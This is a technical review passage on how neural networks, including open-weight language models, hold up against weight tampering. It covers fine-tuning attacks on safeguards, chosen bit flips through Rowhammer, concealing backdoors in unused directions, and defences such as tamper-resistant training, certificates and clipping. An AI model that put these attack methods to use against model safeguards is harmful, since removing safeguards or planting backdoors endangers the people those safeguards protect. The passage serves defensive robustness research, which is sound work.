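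*Weight Spectra Induced Efficient Model Adaptation* (2025) comes closer to measuring the spectral norm of the weight change. It compares the singular values of Llama-3-8B's matrices before and after fine-tuning, and finds that the largest ones grow while the rest barely change. The growth of the largest singular value is a lower bound on the spectral norm of the change, but it may be a poor one, since fine-tuning could also rotate a matrix's main directions without altering its singular values. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) recorded the singular values of every update it studied, which would give the norm directly, but these data are being withheld during peer review. It also warns against treating such statistics as evidence that a model's safety training is shallow or deep.

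### Training a model to resist retraining

Developers who publish a model's weights want its safeguards to survive fine-tuning. A guarantee based on distance can't cover changes as large as the one that installed a safeguard, because reversing that change removes the safeguard. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, therefore assume a limit on the attacker's compute instead, for example 500 training steps.

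The TAR method starts from a model that already has a safeguard. It repeatedly simulates short fine-tuning attacks and adjusts the weights so that the model stays uninformative on hazardous subjects after the attack. A second objective keeps the model's internal activations on harmless text close to their original values. Training the model instead to maximise the attacker's loss worked badly, because the loss rose for the first few steps of an attack and then fell again.

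Tamirisa and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge, on which random guessing scores 25 per cent. They averaged the scores over 24 to 26 fine-tuning attacks.

| Subject | No safeguard | Best alternative, after attacks | TAR, after attacks | General knowledge, before and after TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 61.3% | 35.2% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
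| Chemical security | 47.8% | 44.3% | 27.1% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 41.3% | 28.6% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

This is a large improvement, although general knowledge scores fell by about 11 percentage points. The averages also overstate the protection, because a real attacker needs only one attack that works, and TAR held up less well against some kinds of fine-tuning that were not used in its training. The gain in refusing harmful requests was small. After tampering, these requests succeeded 63.9 per cent of the time with TAR and 72.5 per cent with ordinary refusal training.

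Later tests have been less encouraging. *TamperBench* (2026) subjected 21 open-weight models to nine kinds of tampering and found that defences added after pretraining mostly failed. It also cites an earlier observation that developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while outside tests have found resistance to several hundred at most. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) examines a family of defences that slow fine-tuning by giving the weight matrices very large singular values, and proves that an attacker who knows about such a defence can undo it efficiently.

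Filtering hazardous material out of the pretraining data may work better, because the model then has no hidden knowledge for an attacker to recover. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that models trained on filtered data appear to resist more fine-tuning than any earlier study had tried. The developers made this comparison themselves, and they caution that attacks in different papers are hard to compare.

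None of these step counts converts into a spectral-norm budget. If an optimiser moves each weight by at most 0.00001 per step, 500 steps can move it by at most 0.005. At width 4096, the spectral norm of the change could be less than 1 or as much as 20, again depending on the signs of the individual weight changes.

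## Does more width make a network harder to damage?

Extra width helps if the number of small faults stays fixed as the network grows. It makes no difference, or makes the network easier to damage, if the number of faults grows with the network or if an attacker may change every weight.

The belief that big networks tolerate damage comes from pruning and from tests with random errors. Engineers can often delete many weights from a trained network with little loss of accuracy, which suggests that much of the network is spare. Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019), in *Terminal Brain Damage*, cite an earlier test in which random errors in 2,600 of a network's 2.5 million parameters reduced accuracy by no more than 5 per cent. Neither observation involved an adversary or shows that width was the reason for the tolerance.

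### Averaging over many neurons

The usual argument for width is that each neuron in a wide network contributes little to the output, so damage to a few of them has little effect. This assumes that the faults are few, limited in size and uncoordinated. The random network shows what happens when some of these assumptions fail. Suppose it has one output of typical size 1, and each fault reverses the sign of one weight in a hidden matrix.

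Reversing a weight w changes it by 2w. If both of the neurons it connects are on, the earlier estimate for bit flips (weight change × activation × sensitivity) gives a typical output movement of

```
2·√(2/m) × √(2/m) × 1 = 4/m
```

where m is the width. Both neurons are on only a quarter of the time, so the root-mean-square movement over all weights is 2/m. Random flips push the output up as often as down, so k of them move it by about 2√k/m. If each of the m² weights flips with probability p, then k is about p·m² and the movement is 2√p, whatever the width.

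An attacker picks only flips that push the output in the desired direction, so their effects add up and the number of flips needed is roughly proportional to m. The attacker can also pick weights for which all three factors are unusually large. At width 10,000, the average flip chosen this way changes the output by about 18 times the typical 4/m.

The table gives first-order estimates for one hidden matrix, ignoring neurons that switch on or off. A shift of 3 reverses almost any decision this network makes.

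| Width m | Chosen flips for a shift of 3 | Share of the matrix's weights | Movement from 1,000 random flips | Movement from random flips at p = 0.0001 | Change to every weight for a shift of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 65 | 0.0065% | 0.06 | 0.02 | 1.2% |
| 10,000 | 420 | 0.0004% | 0.006 | 0.02 | 0.12% |
| 100,000 | 3,000 | 0.00003% | 0.0006 | 0.02 | 0.012% |

So damaging a wider network takes more chosen flips, but they make up a smaller share of its weights. If the attacker can also flip weights in the other nine hidden matrices of a ten-layer network, the number of flips needed at width 10,000 falls to about 300. The last column is for an attacker who changes every weight by the same small percentage, up or down. There are m² such changes, each with an effect proportional to 1/m, so the total effect grows with m and a smaller percentage is enough.

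Random flips do far less damage than chosen ones. At width 10,000, 420 random flips move the output by about 0.004, whereas the same number of chosen flips moves it by 3. *Bit-Flip Attack* reports a similar contrast in a trained ResNet-18. Thirteen chosen flips ruined the network, but it lost less than one per cent of its accuracy after 100 random flips.

The figure of 2√p also applies to each neuron's total input, measured against its typical size. Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues (2026), in *From Arithmetic to Logic*, derived the expected squared error for a neuron with inputs x and weights of +1 or −1:

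```
4p(1 − p)·‖x‖² + 4p²·(x_1w_1 + … + x_nw_n)²
```

The squared sum in the second term is typically about ‖x‖², so the whole expression comes to 4p·‖x‖². Its square root is 2√p times the neuron's typical input, whatever the number of inputs n. Over ten layers of the random network, the squared errors add up, and the relative movement grows to about 2√(10p), which is 6 per cent for p = 0.0001.

### Faults that push in one direction

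Averaging doesn't cancel errors that share a direction. Bacellar and colleagues point out that the squared error of a sum of n terms grows with n when the errors are independent and with n² when they have a common bias. ReLU activations are never negative, so the errors caused by a shared bias in the weights can't cancel each other.

Suppose that a hardware fault can only turn stored 0s into 1s. In standard number formats a sign bit of 1 means a negative number, so these faults make positive weights negative but never the reverse. If each positive weight flips with probability p, every neuron's total input falls by about 0.45·p·√m times its typical size. The random part of the error is √(2p) at any width. For p = 0.001:

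| Width m | Common downward shift | Random error |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 2.9% | 4.5% |
| 10,000 | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 45% | 4.5% |

Extra width therefore makes these faults much worse, although only in very wide layers.

Independent flips in both directions also have a slight bias, but it rarely matters. If each bit of an 8-bit integer w flips with probability p, another formula from Bacellar and colleagues gives an average shift of −p(1 + 2w), with a variance of about 21,845·p. For weights centred on zero, the part of the shift shared by all weights is only −p. At p = 0.00001, a neuron in the random network would need about 7 billion inputs before this bias was as large as the random error.

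### More weights to hit

A wider network also takes up more memory, so it has more bits that a fault can flip. Bacellar and colleagues tested networks with one hidden layer, 32-bit weights and widths from 64 to 1,024. Each bit had the same probability of being flipped, and results were averaged over about 100 trials for each setting. At a probability of 10⁻⁵ on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the network of width 1,024 lost nearly 40 per cent accuracy, while the one of width 64 remained robust.

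They take this to confirm that biased errors grow with n². But widening a single hidden layer leaves each of its neurons with the same 784 input pixels. Only the readout neurons gain inputs, and their weights make up about 1.3 per cent of the total.

The number of flips explains the result better. The wide network has 16 times as many weights, so at a fixed flip rate per bit it also has 16 times as many flips.

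1. The dangerous flips are in the top exponent bit, which can turn an ordinary weight into a number of around 10³⁷. On average, 0.5 of these bits flip at width 64 and 8.1 at width 1,024.
2. About half of the flips hit negative weights. These mostly do little harm, because the ReLU turns a huge negative total into zero.
3. A weight attached to a black pixel has no effect on that image, and only about a fifth of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are not black.
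4. An image therefore meets 0.05 harmful flips on average in the narrow network and 0.8 in the wide one. About 5 per cent of images meet at least one in the narrow network, compared with just over half in the wide one.

This rough calculation comes close to the measured losses without assuming that a wide network is more sensitive to any single flip. It also suggests that width would matter less in a format without such dangerous bits. Bacellar and colleagues didn't test this, because they varied width only in 32-bit networks.

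Another of their comparisons does support giving neurons fewer inputs. They compared dense networks with sparse networks of the same storage size, in which at least 90 per cent of the connections were missing. The sparse networks consistently kept their accuracy at higher fault rates, and because the storage size was the same, a difference in the number of flips can't be the reason.

Hong and colleagues tested one bit flip at a time, so the number of flips stayed constant. They called a parameter vulnerable if flipping one of its bits made the network lose more than 10 per cent of its accuracy, then doubled the width of every layer.

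| Task | Layers | Parameters | Vulnerable parameters | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | original | 21,840 | 10,972 | 50.2% |
| MNIST | twice as wide | 85,670 | 42,812 | 50.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | original | 197,726 | 92,058 | 46.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | twice as wide | 776,394 | 363,630 | 46.8% |

The number of vulnerable parameters quadrupled, but their share hardly changed, so a single bit flip at a random position is about as likely to do harm in either network. The share is close to a half because roughly half the weights are positive. When Hong and colleagues replaced the ReLU with a function that lets negative values through, the share rose to 99 per cent.

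Averaging fails here because the size of a fault has no useful limit. An activation of 10³⁶ outweighs the others whether there are a hundred or a million. Capping every activation at 6 reduced the vulnerable share in one network from 47 to 3 per cent, a far larger effect than doubling the width had.

Whether to compare networks at an equal number of flips or an equal rate depends on what causes the faults. Radiation hits a memory in proportion to the memory's size, so an equal rate is the fairer comparison. If the faults come from an attacker who can make only a few flips, it is fairer to compare networks at an equal number.

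Rowhammer, an attack that flips bits by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows of memory, falls between the two. *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models* (2021) assumes that the attacker can't flip more bits than the number of memory pages the model occupies. Storing each weight in one bit was an effective defence partly because it left the attacker too few pages.

A page holds 4 kilobytes, so an 8-bit matrix of width 1,000 fills about 240 pages and one of width 10,000 fills about 24,000. As the width m increases, the number of flips the attacker is allowed grows with m², while the number needed to move a random network's output grows only roughly with m. This constraint therefore restricts the attacker less in wider networks.

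Size may hardly matter against an attacker who can choose precisely which bit to flip. Hong and colleagues simulated Rowhammer attacks on five ImageNet models with 26 to 138 million parameters, and the median number of attempts was 64 for all five.

### Few switched neurons and a nearly linear output

Two other arguments for width come from the theory of wide networks. One is that a small weight change switches only a small share of neurons on or off, so the network keeps working in nearly the same way. This is true, but the share doesn't fall with width. In Lemma 8.2 it is of order ω^(2/3)L, where ω is the spectral-norm budget and L the depth. If the weights in one layer flip sign at random at rate p, about 2√p/π of that layer's neurons switch, or 0.6 per cent for p = 0.0001. Neither formula depends on the width, m. An attacker can also reverse the network's decision without switching any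 neuron, by increasing the outputs of only those that are already on.

A very wide network near its random start is almost linear in its weights. The other argument for width is that this should make the network's behaviour predictable, but it also makes the attacker's job easier. One gradient calculation ranks every possible small change, and the effects of many changes add up. The flip counts for the random network rely on this. The output also gets steeper as √m in this regime, unlike under feature learning.

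### Does spare capacity help the defender or the attacker?

A wide network may compute the same thing in several places, so that one part can make up for damage to another. This works only if training produces such redundancy and the damage leaves some of the copies intact.

Copying every hidden neuron once and halving all the weights in the hidden matrices and the readout makes a network perfectly redundant without changing its output. Reversing the sign of one hidden weight then has a quarter of its original effect, because the weight is half as large and the neuron it feeds has half the influence. An attacker needs four flips instead of one, but the hidden matrices also have four times as many weights, so the attacker must flip the same share of them.

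Against a spectral-norm budget, the copies give no protection. Each hidden matrix W becomes

```
½ · | W  W |
    | W  W |
```

which has the same spectral norm as W. The attacker can copy a harmful change W′ in the same way, at the same ω and with the same effect on the output. The tolerated radius therefore can't increase. Nor do the copies help much against a flipped exponent bit, since halving a number of around 10³⁷ leaves it enormous.

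Experiments with chosen flips show some benefit from width. *Targeted Attack against Deep Neural Networks via Flipping Limited Weight Bits* (2021) compared several attacks on networks of normal and double width, and all of them needed more flips against the wider network. It also cites two earlier papers that observed the same effect of capacity. *Versatile Weight Attack via Flipping Limited Bits* (2022) reports that, in similar tests, its own attack still succeeded every time at double width. These results fit the estimates for both the random and the copied network, which suggest that an attack on a wider network needs more flips but can still succeed.

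Other defences made attackers flip more bits than extra width did. Piece-wise clustering trains a network so that its weights gather around two values. In *Targeted Attack*, this added more flips than doubling the width did, but it reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92.16 to 91.01 per cent. He, Rakin and colleagues (2020) report in *Defending and Harnessing the Bit-Flip Based Adversarial Weight Attack* that clustering and one-bit weights required up to 19 times as many flips against ResNet-20 and 480 times as many against VGG-11.

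Extra width can also help an attacker hide a backdoor, because n known inputs leave more of a wider layer's m directions unused. If the trigger's activations pointed in a random direction, a fraction √(1 − n/m) of their length would lie in the unused directions. The attacker would then need to multiply ω by 1/√(1 − n/m), compared with an attack that didn't have to stay hidden.

For 1,000 known inputs, that means a factor of 3.3 at width 1,100 but only 1.05 at width 10,000. At width 1,000 or below, there may be no unused direction. Unlike random directions, the activations of different real inputs have much in common, so the factor for hiding is larger in practice. Greater width still favours the attacker.

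By contrast, extra width made little difference in the tests by Yu, Wang and Gao. Larger language models were also not reliably more resistant to the single flips that Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan used to attack them. Those models also differ in training and architecture, however, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of width.

### Why two studies of input changes seem to disagree

Two theoretical papers are often relevant to this debate because they seem to reach opposite conclusions about width. Both study small changes to the input and keep the weights fixed.

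In *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (2020), Wu, Chen and colleagues call an image stable if no permitted change to it alters the network's answer, and robust if it is also classified correctly. They trained 34-layer networks on CIFAR-10 with TRADES, a method that balances accuracy against stability using a parameter λ, which sets the weight on stability. The first three rows below use the same λ, and the last three use the λ that gave each width its best robust accuracy.

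| Relative width | λ | Correct | Stable | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 76.3% | 69.3% | 47.8% |
| 5 | 6 | 84.4% | 68.3% | 54.5% |
| 10 | 6 | 84.9% | 67.3% | 54.2% |
| 1 | 9 | 73.8% | 71.9% | 48.0% |
| 5 | 12 | 81.6% | 72.0% | 55.6% |
| 10 | 18 | 82.2% | 72.0% | 56.4% |

At a fixed λ, stability falls slightly as the network gets wider. When λ is tuned for each width, stability is the same to within 0.2 points and the wider networks are much more accurate. A stability score alone can mislead because, as Wu and colleagues note, a network that gives every image the same label is perfectly stable. The network of width 5 at λ = 21 was both more accurate and more stable than the network of width 1 at λ = 6. These results show only that a wide network needs more pressure towards stability during training, not that it must be less stable.

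Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness in deep learning*, measure the average movement of the output when the input changes in a random direction. They also call this measure perturbation stability, but a higher value is worse, whereas in Wu and colleagues' experiments a higher value is better. For the initialisation of Allen-Zhu and colleagues with one output, their upper bound on the movement per unit of input change is of order

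```
√(L³m) · e^(−m/L³) + 1
```

With L = 10 and all constants set to 1, the bound rises to about 430 at width 500, then falls to 35 at width 4,096 and 1.1 at width 10,000. The corresponding bound from Wu and colleagues is of order √(mL), which keeps growing with width.

The difference between random and worst-case directions can't account for the different trends. An input with N coordinates has only N directions, however wide the network is. In the random network with one output, each coordinate of the gradient with respect to the input has a typical size of √(2/m) × √(m/2) = 1, so the gradient's length is √N. For a CIFAR-10 image, N is 3,072, so at any width a worst-case change of length ε moves the output by about 55ε to first order, and a random change of the same length moves it by about ε.

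The growing bound is loose for a very wide random network because it allows for a disturbance that lines up with the steepest direction of the last layers. A disturbance with only N directions can't do this when m is much larger than N. The bound by Dirksen, Finke and colleagues for random networks doesn't grow this way either. Training could still make wide networks steeper, and Wu and colleagues measured larger input gradients in their wider trained networks.

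Zhu and colleagues' MNIST experiments, on fully connected networks with widths from 16 to 16,384, support their account of average changes. When the weights stayed near initialisation, the average movement first rose with width and then fell. In two-layer networks with much smaller starting weights, which let training change the weights a lot relative to their initial size, the average movement fell across the whole range of widths.

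The theorem for this second case covers only early training, and it doesn't compare the change in the output with the output's size. If the starting weights have standard deviation 1/m², the bound on the change falls roughly as m^(−2.5), but the output of the untrained network is only of order m^(−3.5). The output changes less in a wider network partly because the output itself is smaller, so the bound doesn't show that decisions become more robust.

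Neither paper settles whether width makes a network harder to damage through weight changes. Widening a network adds directions in which an attacker can change the weights, without changing the number of input coordinates. Near initialisation, the gradient with respect to a hidden matrix has length about √(m/2), while the gradient with respect to the input stays near √N.

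## Can stability be trained into a network or certified for it?

Stability can be both trained into a network and certified for it, but only within narrow limits. Existing certificates cover either very small weight changes or a few flipped bits. Researchers have tested most of the training methods against altered images or random errors rather than deliberate attacks on the weights.

A certificate is a proof that no weight change within a stated budget alters a particular network's decision on a particular input. It is based on that network's final weights, however they were trained, unlike Lemma 8.2, which describes what usually happens when the weights are random. The product of spectral norms gives a certificate, but a very loose one for deep networks. The certificates below use other measures of size.

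### Certifying a single decision

Weng, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Certificated Model Robustness Against Weight Perturbations*, limit the change to each weight to ε. For an input of class c, they want the largest ε for which the margin stays positive under every permitted change W′:

```
minimum over W′ of [ y_c(W + W′) − largest other output ] > 0
```

Finding this ε exactly takes too long for all but small networks, so they compute a smaller one that is certain to be safe:

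1. Pick a value of ε and work out the range in which each neuron's total input must lie.
2. Where a range includes zero, enclose the ReLU between two straight lines, one above it and one below.
3. Combine the lines into upper and lower limits on the outputs. These limits are linear in the changed weights, so a formula gives their worst values.
4. Raise ε if the margin is still positive and lower it otherwise, until the two cases meet.

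For example, suppose a network with one hidden layer receives the input (1, 1), and its three hidden neurons have total inputs of 1, 0.2 and −1. The output for the correct class is the first neuron's activation, and the rival output is the sum of the other two activations. The margin is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

If the adversary can change each first-layer weight by up to ε, each neuron's total input can change by up to 2ε. Lowering the first neuron's input and raising the second's reduces the margin by up to 4ε, so the decision stays the same for any ε below 0.2. The third neuron doesn't matter because its total input rises only to −0.6 at ε = 0.2, which keeps it off.

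The margin bound of Tsai and colleagues is simpler. For a change to one hidden layer, it states that

```
loss of margin ≤ ε · (sum of the layer's incoming activations)
                   · (sum of the absolute differences between the two readout rows)
                   · (one factor for each hidden layer in between)
```

In the example, this is ε · 2 · 3 = 6ε. It certifies only ε = 0.133 because it counts the neuron that is off. The method of Weng and colleagues detects that this neuron stays off and certifies the full ε = 0.2.

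The straight lines also become less precise in deeper networks. If a total input lies between −0.3 and 0.5, the lower line reaches −0.19 at the left end, although a ReLU never outputs less than zero. This error passes to later layers, which add their own.

If several layers change at once, Weng and colleagues pass ranges from layer to layer. Suppose the incoming activations have midpoints c and half-widths r, and a neuron has weights w. The half-width of its total input is then at most

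```
(|w_1|·r_1 + … + |w_m|·r_m) + ε·(c_1 + … + c_m) + ε·(r_1 + … + r_m)
```

The three terms are again inherited damage, fresh damage and their interaction, measured neuron by neuron instead of by length.

### How large are the certified radii?

Weng and colleagues certified changes to single layers of a ten-layer fully connected network. They compared the results with a "fault sneaking" attack, which changes one layer so that the network misclassifies chosen images but still labels most others correctly. The table gives the largest change to any weight.

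| Layer changed | Certified, MNIST | Attack, MNIST | Certified, CIFAR-10 | Attack, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.000002 | 0.042 | 0.000004 | 0.036 |
| 8 | 0.000026 | 0.048 | 0.00005 | 0.040 |
| 9 | 0.0003 | 0.052 | 0.0007 | 0.056 |
| 10 (output) | 0.0083 | 0.073 | 0.027 | 0.15 |

The largest radius across their four image datasets was 0.035, for the output layer of a network that reads house numbers.

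The method is exact for the output layer because no ReLU follows it. The radius is the margin divided by twice the sum of the incoming activations. The attack needs a larger change there partly because it must not affect other images.

From layer 10 to layer 7, the certified radius on MNIST falls by a factor of about 4,000, while the attack's size falls by less than half. Weng and colleagues take both declines as a sign that earlier layers are more vulnerable. They also note that the bound gets looser with each layer it crosses, and this explains most of the fall in the radius. If the radius kept shrinking at the rate between layers 8 and 7, it would be below 10⁻¹² at the first layer.

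Extra width makes this kind of certificate worse. In the bound of Tsai and colleagues, the factor for each intermediate layer is the largest sum of absolute weights entering one neuron. For a Gaussian matrix of width m, this factor is at least about 1.13·√m, or 72 at width 4096. It grows with width because the bound covers the case where the errors from all the neurons add up in the most harmful way, and a wider layer has more neurons.

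No entry of a matrix can exceed its spectral norm, so a certificate that covers changes of up to ε in each weight of a layer also covers every change to that layer with a spectral norm of at most ε. The certified radius of 0.000002 for layer 7 is about 36 times the limit in Lemma 8.2 for ten layers of width 4096 with C = 1. The certificate also guarantees that the network's decision stays the same, although only for changes to one layer at a time.

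Weng and colleagues used the certified radii to guide quantisation, the rounding of weights to a few bits. Penalising rounded weights that fell outside the certified range raised the accuracy of an eight-layer network by around ten per cent. This gain more likely comes from keeping the rounded weights near the original ones than from the certificate itself. If the largest weight is 0.1, rounding to their six-bit format can move a weight by about 0.003, far outside the certified radius of all but the last layer or two.

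### Proving that no single bit flip succeeds

A per-weight limit suits rounding better than bit flips, which change one weight a lot and leave the rest unchanged. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) therefore check flips directly in *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks*, using what they describe as the first verification method for such attacks. By default, their attacker can corrupt one weight or bias, and the tests allow up to four flipped bits within it.

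Flipping one bit of an 8-bit weight stored as 85 turns it into 84, 87, 81, 93, 69, 117, 21 or −43. The BFAVerifier method covers the seven positive values with a single range from 21 to 117 and handles −43 separately. It then calculates the possible outputs over the whole range, much as Weng and colleagues do. If the result is inconclusive, it splits the range into smaller pieces. Any cases still unresolved go to an exact solver that works through the possible on–off states of the neurons. For ReLU networks, the combined method always reaches the right answer if it has enough time.

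They tested 28 networks that classify handwritten digits, with 8,280 to 6.1 million parameters, each stored in four or eight bits. In each layer they sampled 100 weights and up to 100 biases. For the 8-bit networks, the range calculation alone proved 99.0 per cent of the sampled parameters safe against a single flip on an unaltered image. With four flips allowed per parameter and the largest image changes in the test, it proved about 95 per cent safe. Checking the 8-bit networks took about 15 hours of GPU time, compared with 488 hours for checking each possible flip separately.

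The sample covers about 0.02 per cent of the largest network's parameters. A proof for those parameters doesn't rule out a critical bit elsewhere, and some language models have had only a few critical bits among billions. However, Zhang and colleagues report that the full method could rule out successful flips for most of the networks in their benchmark. Judging from its average speed, the range calculation would need roughly two days on one GPU to check every parameter of the largest network for a single image. A larger network would probably also take longer per parameter.

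Checking a network against several corrupted parameters at once is much harder, since 6.1 million parameters form about 18 trillion pairs. Zhang and colleagues argue that one flip is the realistic case for Rowhammer, because flipping several chosen bits is slow and unreliable. They leave 32-bit floating-point networks for later work because, they say, a flipped exponent bit can nearly always break them.

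Even an incomplete result can help a defender. If the method proves all but 0.01 per cent of the parameters safe, the defender only needs to run integrity checks on the rest.

### Averaging over noisy copies of the weights

Randomised smoothing averages a network's output over noisy copies of the input, as Goldwasser and colleagues proposed doing against backdoors. It works on much larger models because it doesn't require analysing individual neurons. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) used it to guarantee 49 per cent accuracy on ImageNet against image changes of length up to about 0.5.

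Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, apply the same theorem to weights. They add independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every weight and average the model's benchmark score over the noise. If this average is p and someone moves the weights by a total length r, the new average is at least

```
Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ )
```

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian falls below z. The bound holds for any network because it compares only the two clouds of noisy weights, which overlap heavily when r is smaller than σ.

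Chen and colleagues showed that Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with about 7 billion weights, keeps an average safety score of at least 0.9 at σ = 0.003. For p = 0.9, the theorem guarantees a score of at least 0.83 after a weight change of length 0.001. The guaranteed score falls to 0.61 at length 0.003, 0.5 at length 0.0038, and 0.02 at length 0.01.

These distances are tiny for a model of this size. The noise has a length of about 250, which is 65,000 times the distance at which the guarantee falls to 0.5. The harmless fine-tune measured in *Altair-Nidhogg* moved a different model by 6.34, more than 1,600 times that distance. Even a top-bit flip in the Gaussian 8-bit matrix changes one weight by 0.12, about 30 times that distance. Chen and colleagues call their guarantee loose.

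The limit on r is a Frobenius norm taken over all the weights together. If only one 4096 × 4096 matrix changes, a Frobenius radius of 0.0038 guarantees protection against every change with a spectral norm of up to 0.0038/√4096, or about 0.00006. For rank-one changes, the guarantee holds up to a spectral norm of 0.0038.

Experiments by Chen and colleagues show that tolerance of random noise is poor evidence of resistance to an attacker. Three models with 7 to 8 billion weights kept nearly the same scores under moderate random changes to those weights. But the models lost all the tested abilities at the smallest step the experiment took in a harmful direction found using gradients. Larger models tolerated more random noise, but the worst direction remained steep in every model tested.

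### Training against the worst nearby weights

Instead of certifying a finished network, a developer can try to make it more stable during training. The usual formulation is a min–max problem:

```
minimise over W:   maximum over permitted W′ of   loss(W + W′)
```

The inner maximisation searches for the most harmful change to the current weights, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights so that this change does less harm. If a loss has two minima, with curvatures of 1 and 100, moving a weight by 0.1 raises the loss by 0.005 at the first and 0.5 at the second, so this kind of training favours the flatter minimum.

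Two well-known methods approximate the inner problem by taking gradient steps. Sharpness-aware minimisation, or SAM, limits the Euclidean length of the whole weight change. At each training step it moves the weights up the gradient by the maximum length allowed, calculates the gradient there and uses it to update the original weights. SAM is mainly meant to improve accuracy on new data. Tsai and colleagues point out that its theoretical guarantee covers ordinary error on new data, not error after an attack on the weights.

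Wu, Xia and Wang introduced adversarial weight perturbation in 2020 to help networks withstand altered images. Their method alters the training images to fool the network, then changes the weights to make the errors worse. It limits the change in each layer to a fraction of that layer's Frobenius norm. According to Tsai and colleagues, the method narrows the gap between training and test performance on altered images. That gap does not measure how well a network withstands an attack on its stored weights.

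Later work found that robustness to weight changes can compete with robustness to attacked images. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) varied the size of the weight change during training and attacked CIFAR-10 test images. Small weight changes improved accuracy on the attacked images, but large ones reduced it considerably. The paper attributes the drop to the network using capacity to withstand the weight changes, which leaves less for handling attacked images.

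In a ReLU network without bias terms, doubling every weight matrix leaves all decisions the same but doubles the radius of weight changes it tolerates, in any norm. Training against changes of a fixed absolute size can therefore reward larger weights, and so can comparing networks by their certified radii. Limiting changes relative to the size of each layer's weights avoids this.

### Training on the bound itself

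Tsai and colleagues argue that min–max training doesn't carry over cleanly to weights, because both steps act on the same parameters. This reason is weaker than it sounds, since W and W′ are separate variables and only their sum enters the network. But using their gradient attack directly in training didn't produce robust networks, which supports their claim that the method transfers poorly in practice.

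They replace the inner maximisation with their margin bound, which has a formula:

```
ordinary loss + λ · (bound on the loss of margin) + μ · (sum of the matrix norms)
```

The norms in the last term are the largest row sum and the largest column sum of absolute weights. Penalising them reduces the factors by which the bound grows from layer to layer. In one comparison on MNIST, the new loss made each pass through the training data take about 30 per cent longer.

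To test the result, they attacked the trained weights with 200 gradient steps, changing each weight by at most ε. The table shows accuracy for a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, where guessing scores 10 per cent. All three robust versions use μ = 0.0001.

| Training | No attack | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.0015 | ε = 0.0025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.7% | 13.1% | 10.2% | 10.0% |
| Robust, λ = 0.0004 | 51.1% | 33.9% | 23.2% | 11.6% |
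| Robust, λ = 0.0005 | 42.7% | 38.7% | 30.2% | 11.5% |
| Robust, λ = 0.0006 | 38.2% | 30.2% | 24.6% | 17.6% |

At ε = 0.001, the middle setting is almost three times as accurate as ordinary training, but without an attack it is 16 percentage points less accurate. Most of the benefit is gone by ε = 0.0025. Ordinary training also has low accuracy for this dataset even without an attack, so the results may not carry over to more accurate networks.

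The same kind of training also reduced the accuracy lost when weights are rounded. When Tsai and colleagues stored each weight in two bits, accuracy fell by 85 percentage points after ordinary training and by 29 after robust training.

Chen and colleagues pre-trained a language model with 127 million weights while adding random noise to the weights, with standard deviation 0.01, rather than the worst-case change. They then fine-tuned it on ordinary instructions. The model lost less of its earlier ability than models trained with SAM or a form of dropout. This is good evidence about forgetting during harmless fine-tuning, but the experiment didn't include an attacker who chooses the direction of the weight change.

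### Clipping and random bit errors

In 2021, Stutz and colleagues proposed a defence for chips that save energy by running at low voltage, which makes memory errors more common. During training, they limit the size of every weight (clipping) and flip random bits so that the network learns to cope with errors. Clipping limits the largest entry of the weight matrix, not of the change made to it. The random flips in training are set by a rate, with no limit on any matrix norm.

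Clipping helps because it lowers the largest weight, which sets the size of every top-bit flip. In the 8-bit Gaussian matrix of width 4096, clipping all weights at 0.044, twice their typical size, changes fewer than five per cent of them and reduces the size of a top-bit flip from 0.12 to about 0.044. Shrinking all the weights together would not help, because the signal would shrink as much as the errors.

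Random errors are a weak test of security because they can easily miss the few critical bits found in some language models, but they might still be useful in training. In Liu and Chen's random-fault test on OPT-125M, about one trial in twenty was catastrophic. A network trained for thousands of steps at that flip rate would encounter such failures many times and could learn to avoid them. Checking whether it had would require a targeted search for damaging bit flips in the trained network.

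Clipping alone would probably not stop the strongest known searches, because the single flips that Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan found already stay within each layer's range of weights. But Guo and colleagues didn't attack networks trained with clipping, which may depend less on any single weight.

### When the attacker knows the defence

A certificate holds no matter what the attacker knows, as long as the attack stays within the budget. An informed attacker will therefore look for changes outside the budget. If the proof covers changes to only one parameter at a time, the attacker can corrupt two, or corrupt the scale that converts a whole matrix of integers back into weights.

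The smoothing certificate also requires someone to add the noise after the tampering. A company that runs its own model can do this if the attacker can't reach the code that adds the noise. Publishing the weights removes the protection, since anyone who downloads them can run the model without noise.

Among the trained defences, the training loss proposed by Tsai and colleagues has the most direct evidence, because their attack used the defended network's gradients. A stronger search for harmful weight changes could still reduce the benefit. Liu and Chen's rotation also remained beneficial against an informed attacker. Tamper-resistant training of language models has held up less well in independent tests.
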